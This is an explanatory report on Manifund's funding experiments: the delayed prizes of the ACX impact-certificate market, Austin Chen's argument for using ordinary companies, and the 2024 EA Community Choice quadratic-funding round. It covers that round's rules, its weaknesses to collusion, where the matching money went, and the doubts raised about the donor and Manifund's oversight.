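The funders were supposed to judge the projects in 2025. That summer, in *Apply For An ACX Grant (2025)*, Alexander invited people from the market to request their final funding through a form. He joked that he had forgotten about them until Chen reminded him. In October, he wrote in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that he had not "gotten to the impact certificates yet" and would announce the results when they happened.

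Neither he nor the other four funders seem to have announced any prizes by December 2026. Some may have paid privately, although that would be odd for such a public experiment. Manifund told people who invested in the spring of 2024 to expect a decision after a year. They have now waited more than two and a half years, and without the prizes nobody can say whether they chose well.

The 2023 trial shows that judging can work on a small scale. Alexander writes in *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* that he and Manifold promised at least $20,000 in prizes, and that five judges valued all 18 projects after about six months. Some projects had collapsed and lost their investors all their money, while others were worth far more than investors had predicted. But the round covered only forecasting, a subject Alexander knew well, and the prize money was available from the start.

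The 2024 projects would have been much harder to value. Alexander's one-year review of his direct grants, also excerpted in *Manifund*, illustrates the difficulty. A few results were clear enough. One team returned its grant for a cell-imaging system, and a researcher who wanted to influence which flu strains go into vaccines decided it was not feasible. But Alexander found animal welfare grants "hard to assess retroactively" because he did not know how many chickens a good one should save. He had similar trouble with basic science, where grantees could point to published papers but he could not tell whether anything useful had changed.

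ACX Grants did not offer a new impact market in 2025. It received 654 applications, and Alexander and his evaluators funded 42. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2025* describes the round simply as a collection of grants that Alexander selected. He kept the idea that an early funder should share in later success, but planned to use ordinary startup contracts. Some grantees would sign a SAFE, a standard agreement that gives an investor a claim on future shares. Others would sign a SAFE that took effect only if their project became a startup.

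He had a financial reason for this. By his very rough estimate, startups that came out of the first two rounds were worth about $50m. An early investor might typically have owned 5% of them, or $2.5m, while the two rounds had cost about $3m in total. Most of the value came from one company, so similar returns can't be counted on. But any profit would fund future grants, and it would come from a company's market value, so no foundation would have to agree on what a good deed was worth.

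### Chen's case for ordinary companies

Chen reached a similar conclusion in *What happened to impact markets*. The essay begins with a 2026 conference where nobody signed up for his session on the future of impact markets, although the speakers included Paul Christiano, whose proposals had helped inspire the idea, and Alexander.

Chen admits that the plan to prove the idea through small trials did not work. Judging a tiny charitable project takes much the same skill as judging a young company, and few people have it. Coordinating those people also takes a lot of work. The extra effort isn't worth it when a project raises only a few thousand dollars. Chen thinks language models could now reduce some of this effort by helping to price unusual assets.

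He still considers impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy at scale. Markets in the tech industry coordinate trillions of dollars and tens of thousands of people, and he wants AI safety to have something similar now that much more AI money is going to charity. His argument about overheads is convincing, since the work of judging a project does not grow in proportion to its budget. But a larger market would not by itself make funders pay on time. The ACX round needed only about $200,000 in prizes, a small sum for the funders involved, and still has no announced result.

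For now, Chen suggests that founders of charitable projects set up ordinary companies, including public benefit corporations, which have a stated social purpose. Commenters on the EA Forum found this part hard to follow, and one called the writing "highly dense". Chen explained that impact markets are an attempt to invent a way for a nonprofit to sell shares and later pay its early backers. A company can already do this, and company law already covers who owns what and who gets paid. A small funder such as AISTOF could buy shares at the start, and a large one such as Coefficient Giving could later pay the company a prize for good work. The large funder could also invest at a higher valuation and buy out the early backers.

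The commenter replied that this was close to what they had imagined an impact market to be, with a different legal form. They thought it would work if the large funders were reasonably open about how they decided on payments. Chen's proposal has the same weakness as certificates, because shares in a company that earns little from customers are worth only what a later funder chooses to pay.

Many leading AI safety organisations are already nonprofits, so Manifund also plans to demonstrate impact markets with imaginary money. Its Timaeus calculation is the same kind of exercise. Chen compares the plan to the early work of GiveWell, which became known for publishing detailed estimates of how much good charities do. Manifund would compare charitable funds first and individual charities later. Chen hopes that good public estimates will persuade donors to trust Manifund's judgment. He suggests,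 presumably half in jest, that the final buyer of the impact could be God or a future superintelligent AI.

Another commenter thought the title made impact markets sound dead. Chen replied that he had wanted to convey both the lack of excitement among people he knew and his own optimism, but that Manifund's current plans were not "full steam ahead on impact markets".

On LessWrong, a commenter objected that most of the work funded this way would have happened anyway, and that prizes give people little incentive unless they are sure that good work will be paid for. Both problems had come up in Manifund's own trials, the first in the Manifold Community Fund and the second in the ACX round. The commenter suggested three remedies, and *What happened to impact markets* has Chen's answers below it:

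- **Limit a market to a small group**, such as the graduates of one fellowship. Chen found this reasonable but said that at some point it just becomes a prize. He hopes eventually for a single system that can reward good work in any field.
- **Give the best grantees extra money to use as they like.** Chen thinks Coefficient Giving already does this with its very large grants to Resolution and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Ideally, he added, the early funders would get their money back too.
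- **Pay generously for large amounts of work already done.** Chen liked this as well and offered to help any donor who wanted to try it. Manifund couldn't do it alone, he wrote, because it has little money of its own to spend.

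## EA Community Choice: letting community members direct the money

In August 2024, Manifund gave members of the EA community $100,000 of an anonymous donor's money to direct. It then used another $100,000 from the same donor to match their gifts, with a formula that favours projects with many donors. This third programme did not depend on chosen experts or later prizes.

Manifund presented the round as a correction to how EA normally funds itself. A few grantmakers, such as Open Philanthropy and EA Funds, make most of the funding decisions, and Manifund suspected that this process misses local knowledge. Regranting addresses a similar concern by letting a dozen or so experts direct the money, whereas people could take part in this round with $100.

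### Who could claim what

Everyone could claim $100 to give away, and another $100 for each of the following:

- taking Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of their income
- organising an EA group
- having at least 100 karma, the points that readers award, on the EA Forum
- volunteering at an EA Global or EAGx conference, Future Forum or Manifest
- working full time at an EA organisation or on an EA grant
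- having done any of these things before 2022
- having had a Manifund account before August 2024

Manifund handed out the money first come, first served. The pool would have covered 1,000 people claiming the minimum of $100, or 125 claiming the maximum of $800. Manifund said the bonuses recognised different ways of contributing. It called the round "more democratic than technocratic", though an established insider could get eight times a newcomer's budget.

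The round was open to almost anything that helped people learn about EA, meet others in it or do more good, including local groups, coworking spaces, podcasts and software. Manifund suggested that people choose projects based on how much they had already benefited from them. Participants could fund their own projects if they disclosed it in a comment. They could also add their own money, which would count towards the match. Manifund considered letting people pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, but was leaning against it because of "bad vibes" and the extra complexity.

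### How quadratic funding divides a pool

The matching rule is called quadratic funding. As Manifund stated it, a project's match is proportional to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations.

Suppose ten people give $100 each to one project. The square root of each gift is 10, so the ten roots add up to 100, and squaring that gives a score of 10,000. A second project gets a single gift of $1,000, and squaring its square root gives a score of 1,000. Both projects raised the same amount, but if they share a matching pool of $11,000, the first gets $10,000 and the second gets $1,000.

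Manifund called the rule "theoretically optimal" for public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they paid. People usually give too little to public goods because each donor counts only their own benefit. In pure quadratic funding, the match raises each project's total funding to its score. If ten people give equal amounts, an extra dollar from any of them raises the project's total by about $10. Someone who gets 10 cents of benefit from each dollar the project spends will therefore just break even on that extra dollar. Ten such people together get a dollar of benefit from each dollar spent, which is the point where more spending stops being worthwhile.

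That argument assumes an unlimited matching pool. Ten gifts of $100 would require $9,000 in matching, and Manifund had $100,000 for the whole round. With a fixed pool, more matching for one project leaves less for the others, which changes how people should give. Ross Rheingans-Yoo advised participants on the EA Forum to split their money in proportion to how effective they thought each project was. A commenter called harfe gave a counterexample in which three people have $1 each and share a $3 matching pool. The first likes charities A and B equally, the second gives to B and the third gives to C. If the first person gives everything to B, the charities she likes get $2.40 of the match. If she splits her dollar between A and B as advised, they get about $2.32. Rheingans-Yoo accepted the point but expected the error to be small as long as each project was small compared with the pool.

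Another weakness is that participants were spending someone else's money. The theory assumes that donors weigh a gift against other uses of their money, so the size of the gift shows how much they value the project. People in this round could not keep the money, so their choices show only which of the listed projects they preferred. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Manifund's announcement suspected that this was one reason the claim of optimality might not apply to the round. In the commenter's example, two donors would do the most good by both funding a charity they can agree on, but at least one of them does better by giving to a personal favourite instead.

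The formula also rewards coordination. Two project leaders who each give $100 to their own project get a score of 100 apiece. If they each give $50 to both projects instead, both scores rise to 200, although neither project has raised more money. Duplicate accounts can raise scores even more. A single gift of $800 scores 800, while the same money given as $100 from each of eight accounts scores 6,400.

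Lorenzo Buonanno raised both problems in the comments and asked how Manifund would check claims for bonuses. Chen replied that he would rely mostly on people's own reports, perhaps with a quick check that each person existed. His reasons were that he trusted the community, the sums were small, nobody could pocket the money, and donations were public. Manifund would also look for suspicious sign-ups and could change the rules if people exploited them. For a later round, he suggested making people stake $10 of their own money, which they would lose if they had lied. He agreed that collusion was a real weakness of quadratic funding, but said he had chosen it partly because it was a well-known way to get people interested in "weird funding mechanisms".

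The norms on vote trading were not clear to everyone. Jason, who had been a micro-regrantor in the ACX market, asked Manifund to spell out what it expected, since most people see nothing wrong with trading votes. Neel Nanda, whom Manifund thanks for feedback on the announcement, had assumed that such trades were "basically fine here", at least if each side cared somewhat about the other's project. Other participants were probably unsure of the rule too.

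### Who claimed the money and where it went

More than 350 people registered their interest in advance. The claim form was due on 20 August but opened about a day late. Chen had told one person that claims would stay open until the donations closed. But according to Jason, the money ran out within hours, before he could claim any, so only people who happened to be online that day got to direct it.

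Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page lists 79 grants and 340 participants. If all 340 claimed money, they got an average of about $294 each, the basic $100 plus roughly two bonuses. The page shows a total of $978,000, almost five times the size of the round. That total is probably everything the listed projects have ever raised on the site, since Manifund let existing projects join and counted only their new donations towards the match.

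Manifund paid the match from a separate account, whose public page is also called Manifund's *EA Community Choice*. It shows that $99,230 went to 54 projects, and these received the most:

| Project | Match |
|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $24,628 |
| Act I, an experiment in which several AIs and people interact | $14,830 |
| Connect For Animals, a platform for opponents of factory farming | $14,216 |
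| New Roots Institute, which trains young people to oppose factory farming | $10,071 |
| Thrive Philanthropy | $3,133 |
| Animal Advocacy Africa | $2,975 |
| 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice | $2,566 |

The top four projects received 64% of the pool. The median match was about $480, and seven projects got less than $100. The squaring in the formula produces this concentration, which is odd for a rule meant to reward broad support. Lightcone's sum of square roots was only about seven times the median project's, but its match was about 51 times the median. Lightcone received a quarter of the pool, so harfe's objection may have mattered more in practice than Rheingans-Yoo expected.

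The match per dollar raised varied between projects. Manifund's *Animal welfare* shows that Connect For Animals has raised $21,100 in total and Hive's Slack workspace for farmed animal advocates has raised $3,750. Connect For Animals received about $2 in matching funds for every dollar it raised from other sources, and Hive received about 80 cents. If the gifts within each project were of similar size, Connect For Animals must have had roughly two and a half times as many donors as Hive. These ratios are approximate because the totals may include some later gifts.

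The community's preferences were very different from those of Manifund's usual donors. Fifteen projects with animals or factory farming in their titles received about $37,700, or 38% of the match. Ten AI safety projects, including MATS and local PauseAI groups, shared about $4,100, though including Act I and Lightcone, which also has close ties to AI safety, would raise that figure considerably. In 2023, technical AI safety alone had received three-quarters of the money that Manifund sent to projects. AI safety groups may have had less reason to take part because they could ask other funders, and a few hundred dollars matters more to a volunteer group in Nigeria or Latvia.

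In its October newsletter, Manifund reported with some surprise that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had donated $32,000 to one of the projects. It did not name the project or mention whether the gift counted towards the match. Under the rules, it would have counted if he gave before donations closed on 3 September. On its own, a $32,000 gift gives a project a score of 32,000, about the same as 18 people giving $100 each. But the same gift would have roughly quadrupled the score of a project that already had those 18 donors, so one rich donor could still shift a lot of matching money away from other projects.

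### How one couple spent $600

The best outside evidence of how people chose comes from a participant who writes as Arepo. He had claimed $600, but the pool was empty before his partner could claim anything, so they decided together. *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* (September 2024) describes their process. Over three "date nights", they each marked every project yes, no or maybe on their own, then compared notes. They gave $100 to each project both considered a standout, less to those with one such vote, and a small amount to the others they supported.

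They spread the money widely, partly because of the match and partly because they thought one more visible supporter would help a project more than another $10. Arepo looked for concrete plans and a track record, such as a few months of real effort on the project. He cared little about "theories of change", the diagrams charities use to explain how their work leads to results, because one can draw them for anything. He found the animal welfare proposals much more convincing than those on AI, which fits the overall result. He admitted that he was already comparatively sceptical of AI risk, and suggested that the better AI projects might already have had funding.

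One of the projects they both considered standouts was Elizabeth Van Nostrand's completed research on Covid, which received only $274 from the matching pool. Arepo also gave to CEEALAR, a hotel in England for people working on EA projects, where he had volunteered for years. The couple often disagreed, although they were reading the same proposals.

Both disliked people funding their own projects. Arepo thought this threw away the information that made the round valuable and turned the round into a "goldrush". From what he could see, most people with a project on the list gave it nothing, while a handful gave it everything they had. His partner minded less when the project was a group that had benefited the donor. A fault on the site may have limited these donations, because two people reported in late August that they could not donate to their own projects even though the rules allowed it.

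Jason used money he already had on Manifund and chose projects quite differently. Many of the projects were volunteer efforts far from San Francisco and London, and he thought even a small grant would show their organisers that they belonged. Manifund required each project to raise at least $500, so he sometimes gave mainly to make sure a project got something, but he added that not everyone can win a prize.

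Manifund had asked people to give thanks for past help, but Arepo mostly assessed plans and track records, and Jason also wanted to encourage people. The formula adds these together as if they measured the same thing. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to which projects were popular but a poor one to which did the most good.

### Doubts about the donor and about Manifund

The longest argument under the announcement was about whether to accept the money at all. Patrick Gruban, speaking for himself, wrote that groups taking money from an anonymous donor must trust Manifund to have vetted the person, and that EA should have learned from FTX to be careful about this. He then read Manifund's published internal notes and found a deficit of about $43,000 at one point, no apparent independent oversight by the board, and an admission that Manifund's accounting was "pretty loose". He saw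 no sign of serious wrongdoing and credited Manifund for publishing the notes, but he would not join a round under the EA name on these terms. He also thought some groups might not want to be associated with Manifest, which had been controversial.

Chen answered that the donor was "a committed EA" whom he deeply respected. He added that sharing a funding platform implied very little, since a critic of Manifest had raised and donated money on Manifund. Nanda vouched for the anonymous donor behind Manifund's 2023 regranting, but clarified that the two donors might be different people.

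Jason thought weak internal controls should worry Manifund's donors more than the groups it paid. He expected most applicants to get $10,000 or less, and few charities investigate gifts of that size. He was right about the sums, as all but four matches were under $3,200. Gruban accepted that the legal risk was low, but still worried about what a scandal would do to EA's reputation.

Jason also asked who was vetting the many small groups he had never heard of. Chen replied that Manifund usually vets a project by reading the proposal and searching briefly online. He admitted that he might miss a false claim to a Yale degree. Manifund relies partly on the public to notice problems, and by then it had paused two of about 160 grants after outsiders raised concerns.

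### Whether there was a second round

Manifund does not seem to have published the write-up it promised for "someday", or to have said how many people claimed money, whether it found any cheating or what the projects did with their grants.

Chen had said that strong participation would make Manifund keener to run further rounds and might attract institutional donors. He also thought a round needed at least $100,000 to be worth running, which small donations were unlikely to provide. Participation was strong, with nearly 80 projects and a pool that emptied within hours, but Manifund's list of funding rounds in July 2026 includes no second one. Manifund has run regranting every year since 2023. The Community Choice name may have survived, since in a comment on Manifund, apparently from 2026, Chen mentions having recommended $100 "through Community Choice" for a project on companies run by AI.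 He does not say whether this was a new round or money left over from the old one.
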